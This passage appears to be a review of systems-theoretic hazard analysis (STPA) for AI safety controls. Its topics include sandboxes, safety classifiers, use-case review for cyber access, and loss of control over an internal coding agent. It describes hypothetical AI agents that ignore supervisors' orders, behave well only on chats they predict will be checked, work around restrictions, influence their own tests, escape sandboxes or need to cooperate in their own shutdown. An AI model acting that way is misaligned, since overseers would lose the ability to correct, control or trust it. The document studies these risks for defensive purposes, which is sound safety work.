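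In practice, isolation is therefore partial. In Carlucci and colleagues' generic developer, at least some internal agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) run in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with limited outside access. The restrictions include lists of permitted websites, access to only selected internal tools, and blocks on some of the riskier actions. A person usually has to approve any command outside the permitted types.

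Someone has to write these lists, but Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents don't specify who writes such policies, though they name the mechanisms that enforce them. The developers may well have people who do this but haven't mentioned them. If they don't, nobody oversees the list as a whole. Each addition may be reasonable when an employee asks for it, but after a year the permitted list may be far wider than anyone would have approved at once.

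In the invented company, the infrastructure team both writes the list and enforces it. Under deadline pressure, it will probably approve its own exceptions too readily. Requiring the safety team to approve additions would separate the two jobs, but it would also add another control action to analyse.

The team also needs evidence that the rules hold. The written rules show only what the team intended, and connection logs show only the traffic that passed the points where the company records it. An empty log can therefore mean that nothing happened or that traffic took an unrecorded route. A direct test is better evidence. Before each run, a harmless program inside the sandbox tries to reach a destination that is not on the list, and the team checks that the attempt fails. This test covers only the destinations the program tries at that moment, so the team has to repeat it whenever the rules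 change.

Evidence of this kind appears to be thin. The developer that Carlucci and colleagues describe has not evaluated the sandboxes and classifiers around its most autonomous agents against its own list of risk pathways. It recognises that a capable model could escape if sandbox settings are faulty. Escape is a practical possibility. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) refers to a summer of "sandbox escaping hacks".

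### Hard-coded responses

Developers now use *classifiers*, programs that learn from examples to judge which category a text belongs to, to decide when to give a "hard-coded response". The reply may still be fixed, but a statistical judgement triggers it, rather than a match with a list of forbidden questions. A filter that searched for forbidden words would stop many chemistry teachers and miss anyone who phrased a request differently.

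A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the safety team sets the threshold at which the filter steps in. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous exchanges and also blocks more harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a very accurate filter makes most of its blocks in error. Suppose customers have a million exchanges with the model each day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will produce:

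- 95 correct blocks
- 5 misses
- about 1,000 false alarms

More than 90% of the requests it blocks are harmless. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever dangerous requests are rare enough.

Anthropic accepts many false positives in cybersecurity because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the person intends to repair it or exploit it. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models as conservative and says they block most cybersecurity work. The company is still trying to reduce false positives for programmers who want to write secure code.

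Anthropic also tested the blocks, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports. Its model Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. Under the safeguards for ordinary customers, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.

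This is good evidence that the filter recognises openly offensive work. But even if the 50 attempts were independent, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 6%, and the uncertainty is larger because five attempts at the same challenge are not independent. The results also don't measure false alarms, since a filter that blocked every request would have scored equally well. To measure those, the safety team in the example would need a second test set of harmless requests, preferably ones that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

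Customers may complain when the filter refuses a harmless request, but those who receive dangerous help have no reason to report it. Complaints therefore push the team only toward loosening the filter's threshold. Carlucci and colleagues expect developers to relax their alert thresholds over time for a similar reason, since false alarms take up staff time every day. They base this prediction on how such systems work and had no operational data to check it.

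### Use-case review

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is an elaborate form of use-case review, with three levels of access for cybersecurity work. According to Help Net Security:

- Defense Access covers tasks such as investigating incidents and analysing malicious software.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems, to find their weaknesses.
- Specialized Access covers tests of high-risk systems such as power grids and flight operating systems, and has the fewest blocks.

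Reviewers learn more about applicants at the higher levels. For Defense Access, an applicant must pass an identity check, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also verifies the company and requires controlled credentials and phishing-resistant login. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the highest level, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. A developer can also separate users by offering a different model for specialised work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026.

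The reviewer's decision now changes how the filter behaves, whereas Koessler and Schuett listed the two as separate controls. In Anthropic's test, the classifiers blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point under Defense Access, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. With no safeguards, it succeeds 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). On this test, approval for Red Team Access removes essentially all the protection that the filter provided. Anthropic keeps some real-time blocks at that level, for example against deploying ransomware.

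One mistaken approval therefore weakens both the filter and the review, so an analyst would be wrong to count them as two independent barriers. The company should check an approval at least as carefully as a decision to switch off part of the filter.

After approval, the reviewers depend on what they can observe of the customer's use. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data so that it can monitor for misuse. It temporarily exempts organisations already approved to use certain models without data retention, until a system is available that lets eligible companies store the data themselves. Some customers have good reasons to want an exemption, since a security firm's conversations may describe its clients' unfixed vulnerabilities. But if the reviewers in the example granted one, they would have to state what feedback they still had.

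Approval also has to end at some point. In the invented company, it lapses after twelve months, or sooner if the customer changes owner or asks for a different use. Without such a rule, customers could keep their access after the reviewers' information about them is out of date. A command to end access may also fail to take effect. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, a formally withdrawn permission continues to work because the system still accepts a credential issued before the change. The reviewers therefore need confirmation that the account can no longer do what they have forbidden, not just a note in the file that they withdrew access.

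### The three controls against the four types

The analyst now checks one command from each control against the four types of unsafe control action.

| Control action | Missing | Wrong in its context | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure team blocks connections outside the list | Does not block an unlisted connection while an internal model is running [H-3] | Blocks a connection that customers' requests have to pass through [H-5] | Starts blocking after the run has begun [H-3] | Stops blocking before the run has ended [H-3] |
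| Filter replaces an answer with a fixed reply | Does not replace an answer that gives enough help to make a named class of weapon [H-1] | Replaces an answer that an approved defender needs during an attack [H-5] | Replaces the answer after the customer has received the dangerous part [H-1, H-2] | Empty |
| Reviewers grant access | Do not grant access to a qualified security team that needs it [H-5] | Grant access for offensive work to a customer with no right to test its targets [H-2] | Grant access before completing the checks [H-2], or after the defender needed it [H-5] | Empty |

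Two cells are empty because replacing an answer and granting access are single events, and only a command that continues over time can last too long or stop too soon. Blocking connections continues throughout the run. Access that lasts too long is still dangerous, but the analyst records it under the reviewers' other command, as a missing or late withdrawal.

The wording of the command determines where such an entry goes. If the analyst had described the reviewers' command as "keep the account open", the command would have had a duration, and that danger would have gone in the last cell. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about brakes, which a designer can control with one continuous command or with separate commands to start and stop. Either version works as long as the analyst doesn't mix them and lose the entry.

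For this reason, empty cells are worth rechecking. Carlucci and colleagues analysed seven control actions and left nine of the 28 resulting cells empty. Seven of these make up the whole duration column. The other two concern timing and are harder to justify. One is for replacing a harmful output with an answer from a trusted model, although the replacement could come after somebody had used the original. The other is for an agent's commands to a computer, although an agent could issue two sensible commands in the wrong order, such as deleting a set of files and then trying to copy them.

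Some cells contain more than one danger. Access comes in levels, so reviewers can grant too much or too little. Leveson and Thomas treat such errors of amount as varieties of the "wrong in its context" type. A full table for this company would therefore have separate entries for a defender who gets too little access and a customer who gets too much.

Thomas turns the entries into requirements using a pattern: the controller shall provide the command in one set of conditions and shall not provide it in another. The filter shall replace answers that give dangerous help, and it shall not replace answers that approved defenders need. The same answer can fit both descriptions, as with the pesticide question. The filter therefore needs information about who is asking, and it depends on the access reviewers for that information.

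### One loss scenario for each control

Network isolation is lost if the infrastructure team stops blocking connections before a run ends. In one scenario, an internal run lasts three days. On the second day, the task requires a software package from a site not on the permitted list, so an engineer opens a connection. The engineer plans to close it within the hour, but their shift ends first. The next engineer checks the list, which omits temporary exceptions, and concludes that the connection is closed. No alarm sounds because the monitoring software treats exceptions as permitted traffic. The model keeps an open connection until the run ends, even though the firewall, the list and the alarm all work as designed.

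Every exception must expire automatically at a set time, and the engineers' display must show which connections are currently open. This is a stronger requirement than a reminder to close connections, which would depend on the same engineers remembering it. It helps when people forget, but does much less against someone who opens a connection on purpose, like the researcher in Koessler and Schuett's sketch who believes the model is conscious.

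In the scenario for hard-coded responses, the filter keeps refusing programmers who want to repair their own code, and hundreds of them complain. The safety team concludes that the filter is too strict and raises the threshold for the whole category. A few weeks later, the filter lets through a working attack on somebody else's computers. The filter followed its rule exactly, but the safety team erred by judging it only from complaints, which covered wrongful refusals but not attacks that the filter failed to block.

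Reading a random sample of allowed exchanges would rarely reveal a dangerous one. With the invented figures above, about five dangerous exchanges a day get through among almost a million harmless ones, so an employee who read 1,000 allowed exchanges would have about one chance in 200 of finding even one miss. The requirement should instead be that the safety team measure both kinds of error before it changes a threshold, using a collection of requests that specialists have already labelled as dangerous or harmless. The specialists also have to keep adding recent requests so that the collection doesn't become out of date.

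For use-case review, suppose the reviewers grant a security firm access for offensive work, although the firm has no right to test its targets. The firm is genuine. It passes the identity check, its staff have the right experience, and it names the systems it intends to test. The reviewers take the firm's good standing as evidence that the owner of those systems has agreed to the test, but the owner has not. Later usage reports don't reveal the mistake, because authorised and unauthorised tests involve the same activity. Carlucci and colleagues describe the general pattern as accurate feedback about the wrong property.

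Anthropic's rule that participants in Red Team Access may test only systems they are authorised to assess governs the customer's conduct. A reviewer cannot tell from the rule alone whether the authorisation exists. Under the invented company's new requirement, reviewers must confirm permission with the systems' owner before granting access, and access must end when that permission ends.

Contacting owners will lengthen the review, which makes late approval, one of the entries in the grid, more likely. Anthropic reduces the effect of a similar delay by giving qualifying organisations Defense Access while their applications for Red Team Access are under review, which may take a few weeks. The invented company could do the same, so that a customer waiting for permission to attack its own systems could defend them in the meantime.

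### How the work grows

The grid for three commands had 12 cells. The full control structure has eight control actions, which make 32 cells, and adding the missing stop command would make 36. Each filled cell may contain several unsafe control actions, each with several possible causes.

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed seven control actions and found 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 loss scenarios, or roughly 11 scenarios per unsafe control action. At the same rate per control action, the eight control actions here would produce almost 290 scenarios. The researchers had used a language model to generate the scenarios and found them far too specific to be useful for such a simple system. They had another instance of the model sort the scenarios into general patterns, of which their published table lists 35.

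The more formal procedure for step four could reduce this burden. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, has the analyst work down from broad classes of scenario instead of searching backwards from every entry. As Carlucci and colleagues summarise the method, it has four classes:

- The controller gives an unsafe command although its feedback is correct.
- The controller gives an unsafe command because its feedback is wrong or late.
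- The controller gives the right command, but something stops it on the way.
- The right command arrives, but the controlled process does not respond as expected.

With four classes for each of 32 cells, there would still be up to 128 places to check, but a reviewer can at least see which ones the analyst left blank.

The number of interactions between control actions grows faster than the number of cells. Doubling the control actions from eight to 16 more than quadruples the possible pairs, from 28 to 120. Some pairs matter a great deal, such as a reviewer's approval and the filter's decision to block. Most probably don't, but somebody has to look at each pair before dismissing it.

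Leveson and Thomas keep the numbers down by starting with a few broad controllers and adding detail later. An entire flight crew can be one controller at first, and so can an infrastructure team. This saves a lot of work but can hide a cause. In the isolation scenario, one engineer knew that the connection was open and the next believed it was closed. If the diagram shows only "infrastructure team", the analyst has a single process model to examine, which can't represent both engineers' beliefs. The analyst would have to divide the team into shifts to see the problem, which adds another controller and four more cells for every command it can give.

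## Published analyses of AI systems

Researchers have applied STPA to several AI systems. In most of these analyses, they worked from public documents or hypothetical systems and did not observe the controls in use.

*From Silos to Systems*, an early study by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, used case studies from 2024 to show how unsafe control actions in narrow systems, which are built for a single job, could lead to losses. Elif Ayvali's essay *Beyond Alignment*, from March 2025, applied STPA to the process of developing AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) used a protocol for controlling an untrusted model as an example and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the method's steps for controllers that learn by trial and error, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to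 a hazard-analysis tool that relies on a language model.

### An internal coding agent

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent that a hypothetical, generic AI developer runs internally, with permission to change the company's own code. They based the company on safety frameworks, risk reports, blog posts, legislation and the system cards that developers publish with new models, and they warn that no real developer necessarily has these exact controls. They chose internal use because such an agent may be able to change the company's infrastructure, and perhaps how the company trains and tests the agent itself.

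They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company with a working stop button can still have lost control if the damage is done before anyone presses it.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against estimating probabilities. Analysts of cyberattacks have decades of records and a standard way to divide an attack into stages, but loss of control has no agreed stages and no catastrophic case on record. Tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are also still immature.

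The six losses are all losses to the developer:

- intellectual property
- adherence to its own ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue or shareholder value
- legal standing
- human control over its infrastructure or code

Carlucci and colleagues count deaths and injuries as losses to society and leave them out to keep the analysis manageable. This is defensible, but it means readers can't trace any scenario to a casualty, which makes it harder to see which scenarios matter most.

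The table paraphrases their eight hazards. The illustrations are invented.

| Hazard | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task needs | An agent asked to correct a typing error can also delete a database |
| AI output enters the company's systems without effective independent checking | A reviewer approves 2,000 lines after reading the agent's summary |
| Only automated programs filter monitoring data before a person sees it | A filter discards the one alert that mattered |
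| Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy | The company upgrades the model and keeps the old monitoring |
| The AI's task goes beyond what the company has validated it for | An agent tested on web pages rewrites encryption code |
| The AI acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene | An agent finishes a harmful change before anyone reads the alert |
| The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it | An agent writes the tests that later check its own code |
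| The company can't safely roll back or shut down the AI | Stopping the agent would also stop the release of urgent repairs |

Several of these hazards describe weak oversight rather than a dangerous state of the model or the code. Like "brake failure", they are too narrow by Leveson and Thomas's rules. An analyst who starts from "safeguards do not match the model" may overlook harmful changes that get past safeguards that do match. However, the oversight team is inside the system boundary, so its condition is part of the system's state, and the company can look for a mismatch before any harm occurs.

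Carlucci and colleagues use this mismatch as their main example. Their constraint is that safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. If the safeguards fall behind, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to work they can cover. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit everything it did while the safeguards were behind, and keep it halted until they pass a new check.

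### The stop command that comes too late

The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer, and the coding agent. The engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions, or kill the instance, ending that running copy of the model. The oversight team can also kill the instance, or replace the agent's output with an answer from a more trusted model. The agent writes code and runs commands. The company's codebase is at the bottom of the diagram.

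Carlucci and colleagues focus mostly on one unsafe control action, in which the oversight team kills the instance only after the agent has produced dangerous output. They highlight two causes. The first is *procedural delay*, in which the team sees that it should act but the company's decision process takes too long. The second is *late feedback*, in which the evidence waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team.

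The two causes need different remedies. If the procedure is slow, the company could let whoever is on duty stop a run without asking permission. That wouldn't help a team that has not yet heard about the problem, which needs faster monitoring or a slower agent. One of the paper's constraints provides for slowing the agent. If it works faster than its overseers can monitor it, the company must throttle it or hold back its output until they catch up.

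Feedback could arrive very late, because the half-hour wait for human review starts only when an interaction ends, and some agents work alone for a day. By the time a reviewer opens the case for a day-long run, the run is already over. Only the engineer, or the classifiers that block individual actions during the most autonomous work, could stop it earlier.

The published tables link the late stop to two more causes: the warning may be buried in routine data, or automated systems may have passed the harmful output on before the stop arrives. The grid links the hazard of mismatched safeguards to the oversight team stopping the agent late, but not to the team failing to stop it at all. It also doesn't link the late stop to the hazard that the AI acts faster than its overseers, which looks like the closest match. The need for the agent to cooperate in its own shutdown appears as a problem only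 for the engineer's stop command, although the oversight team would presumably face it too.

A more interesting omission concerns permissions. One entry in the grid is that the engineer changes the agent's permissions when they were already appropriate. Koessler and Schuett's researcher, who secretly connects a model to the internet, would belong there. The table offers four kinds of explanation for this entry:

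- Someone overreacts to an earlier incident.
- Someone misunderstands what the task covers.
- An old credential defeats the change.
- The agent works around a restriction.

Nobody in these explanations wants the model to have more access, and none of the 35 general patterns includes an employee who deliberately helps the model. The grid had a place for the researcher, but the list of causes, which a language model had drafted and condensed, did not include this motive.

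### Duties with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues added two companion methods to STPA. One is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers use on an early description of how a system is supposed to work. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from the public documents. They then listed 21 control relationships and recorded for each one who acts, on what, and with what feedback. Where the documents didn't address a governance question, they marked the element as absent instead of guessing.

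This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents cover monitoring and enforcement fairly fully, and most of the doubts there are about quantity, such as whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code. They have much less on who is in charge. Four duties have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, with quarterly summaries for the authorities
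- pausing or restricting the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the summaries and the incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't confirm it.

They also report that the documents name an executive who may approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce a model's use. This seems overstated, because according to their own table, the same executive may restrict the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. But no document names the person who withdraws a model already in use when something goes wrong, which is a narrower but still serious gap. If the staff don't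 know who this is either, they will spend the start of an emergency finding out, causing a procedural delay.

The researchers designed a second pass to check the published rules against outside evidence, including whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting. Their reported findings come from the first pass, so these findings concern the documents and not the companies' conduct.

### How sound controls wear away

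The other companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), starts from controls that work. The analyst describes each activity in the system and how much its results normally vary, then looks for combinations of variations that cause trouble even though each is acceptable alone. In this analysis, the main activities are using the agent, writing the code, reviewing and merging it, and monitoring the sessions. Two background activities supply the computers and the policies. Carlucci and colleagues found four ways in which the controls could lose their effect.

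The first is drift. The same policies govern the agent's permissions, code reviews and monitoring, and staff adjust all three under the same pressure to get work done. Exceptions accumulate, someone deletes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the controls, so a problem that one barrier used to catch may now pass through them all.

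A routine model upgrade can also create the hazard of mismatched safeguards immediately. The monitoring was tuned to the old model's behavior, and staff may start using the new model before anyone has adjusted the monitoring.

The codebase also changes, but more slowly. The agent reads existing code to decide what to write next, and later it reads its own contributions too. After some months, the tests and documentation also increasingly reflect its judgement. If the agent habitually leaves out a security check, the tests may come to accept code without it.

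In the last pattern, the reviewer receives the agent's explanation along with the code. A reviewer who has read that a change merely simplifies a login page tends to confirm that explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers too, so more time would not fix it. Showing the code before the explanation might help. The reviewer may also lack the monitoring system's risk score, which can arrive after the code has been merged.

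FRAM has its own limits here, because its users normally observe people at work and the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't suit an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. Not every suspicion became a finding. The researchers discarded two patterns they had first proposed, one because the assumed controls made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

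Carlucci and colleagues argue that testing the model alone would have produced none of these findings. This is plainly true of many of the findings. Measuring how well a model writes code or whether it deceives its users can't reveal that nobody has the job of pausing it.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these problems occurs at a real company. They decline to rank the problems because a ranking without incident records would look more precise than it is. Developers hold the records that could show whether the problems occur, including the time between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the number of agent-written changes per reviewer. The researchers propose that companies publish summaries and give auditors the full figures in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

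### Prompts for human analysts

Earlier, in December 2025, Barrett and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the coding-agent study, tried to make step four easier by writing a table of prompts. They took a simple control loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, and asked how the characteristics of AI could cause each part of the loop to go wrong.

They describe 16 scenarios in detail. Five concern how the supervisors decide. For example, they may know they should take the AI offline but be unwilling to because the business depends on it, or they may relax a rule after a quiet year that may have been luck. Six concern what the supervisors believe. If they underestimate the model, they give it safeguards that are too weak, and if they overestimate it, they rely on it for work it can't do. Four concern an AI that does not carry out commands. The last concerns the channel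 for commands, and in it an AI rejects a genuine order by claiming the sender is an impostor.

An engineer can read the table from effect to cause, starting with a hazard in a particular system. Barrett and colleagues also show how to reverse it for policymakers, who may prefer to start with a characteristic such as deception and trace its effects.

The prompts were tried out on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any plan for a bombing. Human analysts act on the flags. The agent's supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, compare the flags with news of threats from other sources, and can add or remove the terms that should trigger a flag. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bombing threat that nobody has identified.

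Two of the scenarios are hard to tell apart. In one, the supervisors order the agent to flag every chat containing a certain term. The agent works out that this would swamp the human analysts with false alarms, and ignores the order. The supervisors notice and force it to comply, which makes a missed threat more likely. In the other, the agent was trained to value privacy, so it leaves some threatening chats unflagged because a flag would identify the people in them. In both cases the supervisors see an agent that fails to flag chats, but correcting it would improve safety only in the privacy case. The supervisors would need to know why the agent left a chat unflagged, and they would need evidence of its results from a source other than the agent.

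In another scenario, the agent knows how the supervisors choose chats to check, predicts which ones they will look at, and behaves well on those. The supervisors then overestimate how many threats the agent catches. An obvious requirement would be to choose the chats at random and hide the choice from the agent.

The example has minor flaws. Its list of losses omits wrongly accusing an innocent person, although a later table mentions people affected by false alarms. One unsafe control action is that a supervisor "believes the AI agent is safe" and puts it back into use, but the belief belongs in step four.

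Barrett and colleagues found their prompts straightforward to use, but they tried them on a case they had invented. They didn't compare the prompts with another method, and they don't claim that the table is complete. The table covers AI in operation, not in development, and excludes groups of interacting agents, AI systems that modify their own training, and people inside or outside the organisation who try to subvert the controls. An analyst who relied on the prompts would therefore be unlikely to think of Koessler and Schuett's researcher.

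### Limits that software can enforce

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose turning hazard analysis results into rules that a separate program enforces each time an agent uses a tool.

One example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent moves the meeting and tells Bob the reason, so the user's medical information is disclosed without an attacker being involved.

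Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then treat a violation of each value as a loss. For example, leaked private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late notice is a loss because attendees value timely news. They then ask which behaviour could cause each loss and write two requirements: emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about any change.

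A language model may interpret such requirements loosely, so Doshi and colleagues restate them in terms that software can check. All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. Bob is attending the meeting but not the appointment, so the software would let the new meeting time through and block the medical reason, even in a paraphrase. The second rule is that the agent must follow every change with one email to each attendee. There are four ways to enforce rules of this kind:

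| Treatment | Calendar example |
|---|---|
| Always block | Putting private data into an email |
| Always require | Emailing each attendee after a change |
| Allow without asking | Sending each attendee a first notice of the change |
| Ask the user | Including private information in a particular email |

The program checks each action before the agent can carry it out, which avoids the late stop in the coding-agent study. It also asks the user only when an answer could prevent a loss. This matters because people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them out of habit.

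The rules can conflict. A cautious developer might forbid all email once the agent has listed the calendar, since the emails could contain private details. But then the agent could not send the notices that the other rule requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would avoid this problem.

The researchers checked the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching for cases that violate a requirement. The search quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The search covered every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, but only in a model of the system. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends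 on correct labels, because the software would let the medical appointment through if a tool labeled it "public".

Doshi and colleagues' analysis is also less than a full STPA. Their procedure has no control structure and doesn't check for the four types of unsafe control action, so most of it corresponds to STPA's first step. That may be enough for an agent with three tools. They restrict the approach to agents built for a particular task, for much the same reason that Khlaaf would assess each use of a model separately.

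### Attackers who use the same method

Rules like these can only prevent hazards that somebody has thought of. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, ran an exercise that gives some idea of how much an analysis can miss. In the exercise, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, one team defended an imagined system using STPA-Sec, the security variant of STPA, and another team attacked it.

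The system was a swarm of surveillance drones around a military base. One person supervised the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer vision model looked for intruders. The attackers used a modified STPA-Sec and had incomplete knowledge of the system. They began by inferring the responsibilities any system of this kind must have, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it sees. The defenders' design included every responsibility they inferred.

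Both teams listed the same four losses but in a different order. The defenders put death and injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put sensitive information first. Their lists of hazards were also largely the same, although the defenders missed one that the attackers had included, a drone that nobody can control.

They agreed much less about attacks. The attackers proposed 21, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had anticipated ten and missed 11. Ten of the 21 attacks at least partly succeeded. Walsh and colleagues don't report how many of those ten the defenders had foreseen, so it is unclear how much protection foresight gave. It did help in one case, when an attack by intruders disguised as friendly troops failed because the defenders had planned a way to identify their own side.

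Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, and that a wargame helps assess how complete their defences are. The second conclusion has better support. The defenders had finished their analysis but still missed about half of what the attackers came up with, and the attackers' list was probably incomplete too. The slides describe a single exercise with one team on each side, so the proportion could easily be different next time. No team defended the same base with another method, so it is impossible to tell how much of the defenders' foresight came from STPA-Sec.

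## Does STPA find causes that other methods miss?

The wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran did not show how STPA compares with other methods. Testing that requires applying different methods to the same system and comparing the causes they find. Researchers have done this a few times outside AI, mostly with cars, trains and aircraft.

Leveson and Thomas expect STPA to find every cause the older methods find and many more. Marvin Rausand and Stein Haugen, who wrote a textbook on risk assessment, think it may find different causes rather than all the same ones plus others. If Leveson and Thomas are right, a company with enough time for STPA can drop fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), but if Rausand and Haugen are right, it would miss some causes by doing so.

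*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier comparisons of STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA came from people who had presented STPA or helped to develop it, and so had a stake in the result. The paper also summarises several studies with results favourable to STPA. In one, analysts applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and reported that they found every cause in the fault tree analysis used for its certification, plus others in software, system design and integration. In another, analysts used STPA to examine a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean and identified 19 safety requirements that two official documents lacked.

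These were real systems, and a reader can check whether a document contains a requirement. But in both cases the STPA team did its work after an earlier analysis. A second analysis of a complicated system tends to turn up something new whatever the method, so a fair test has to give each method the same starting point.

### An experiment with 21 students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a test of this kind at the University of Stuttgart. The researchers randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: the controller of a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, or the equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.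 At the end of each session, the group agreed on one list of safety requirements for the software, making nine lists in all.

| Average of three lists | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA scored highest on both measures of output, and the differences in effectiveness were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure in the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the true items found. But nobody knew the true number of requirements, so they divided the length of each list by the total that all three methods had produced. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two lists for the same system shared a requirement, or if shared requirements were counted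 more than once. The first explanation is hard to believe, because the three groups studied the same brakes.

The row therefore probably shows how much each group wrote. It can't show whether the STPA groups found anything the others missed, which is what Leveson and Thomas disagree about with Rausand and Haugen. Trivial requirements also counted as much as vital ones.

The second row is more relevant to the question because it counts kinds of requirement, such as those about missing inputs, wrong outputs or missing feedback. STPA leads FMEA by seven percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between lists for the same method (a standard deviation of 10 points for STPA and 15 for FMEA). The researchers also took some of their categories from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which gives STPA an advantage because it prompts people to look for some of the things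 being counted, such as missing feedback.

Much of STPA's lead in the first row also came from extra time. The STPA groups found a 36% larger share of the requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so their lead per minute was only about 10%. They used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more in a longer session.

The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, and considered STPA more applicable to software than FMEA. Only five of them had any background in safety analysis. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners with brief training produce longer lists with STPA, but much weaker evidence about professionals or about which causes end up on the lists.

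### A hazard that only the older method caught

Sulaman and colleagues compared the results of STPA and FMEA item by item for a car's collision avoidance system, which detects an obstacle with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Beer, who had long experience with safety-critical systems, then analysed it with FMEA from the same documents, without reviewing the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they roughly estimated that their analyses took about equally long.

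The STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 21. (Many of these "hazards" would be component failures or unsafe control actions in Leveson and Thomas's terms.) The text of the paper gives 13 hazards in common, nine found only with STPA and eight found only with FMEA. The table that matches the two lists has 11 found only with STPA. The discrepancy arises because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so 13 entries on one list correspond to 11 on the other. After merging the duplicates, there are 30 different hazards:

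| Found with | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

This result favours Rausand and Haugen. The FMEA analyst missed half of what the STPA analyst found, including cases in which a false signal makes the car brake unnecessarily. The STPA analyst missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which a software defect could cause. No other failure in the analysis had a higher FMEA risk score, which multiplies severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

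STPA probably missed this because its grid of 14 commands doesn't include switching to manual braking. The closest command is a signal that resets the system when the driver brakes. In FMEA, the analyst works through a list of components and what each one does. That list included the brake actuator, so the analyst had to consider how the switch to manual braking could fail.

A defender of STPA could blame the analyst for the omission. A fuller control structure would have included the switch, and several of the 14 "commands" are actually feedback, such as the signal that carries the radar's readings to the controller. This criticism of the study may be fair, but no comparison could ever count against STPA if we credit the method for every discovery and blame the analyst for every omission.

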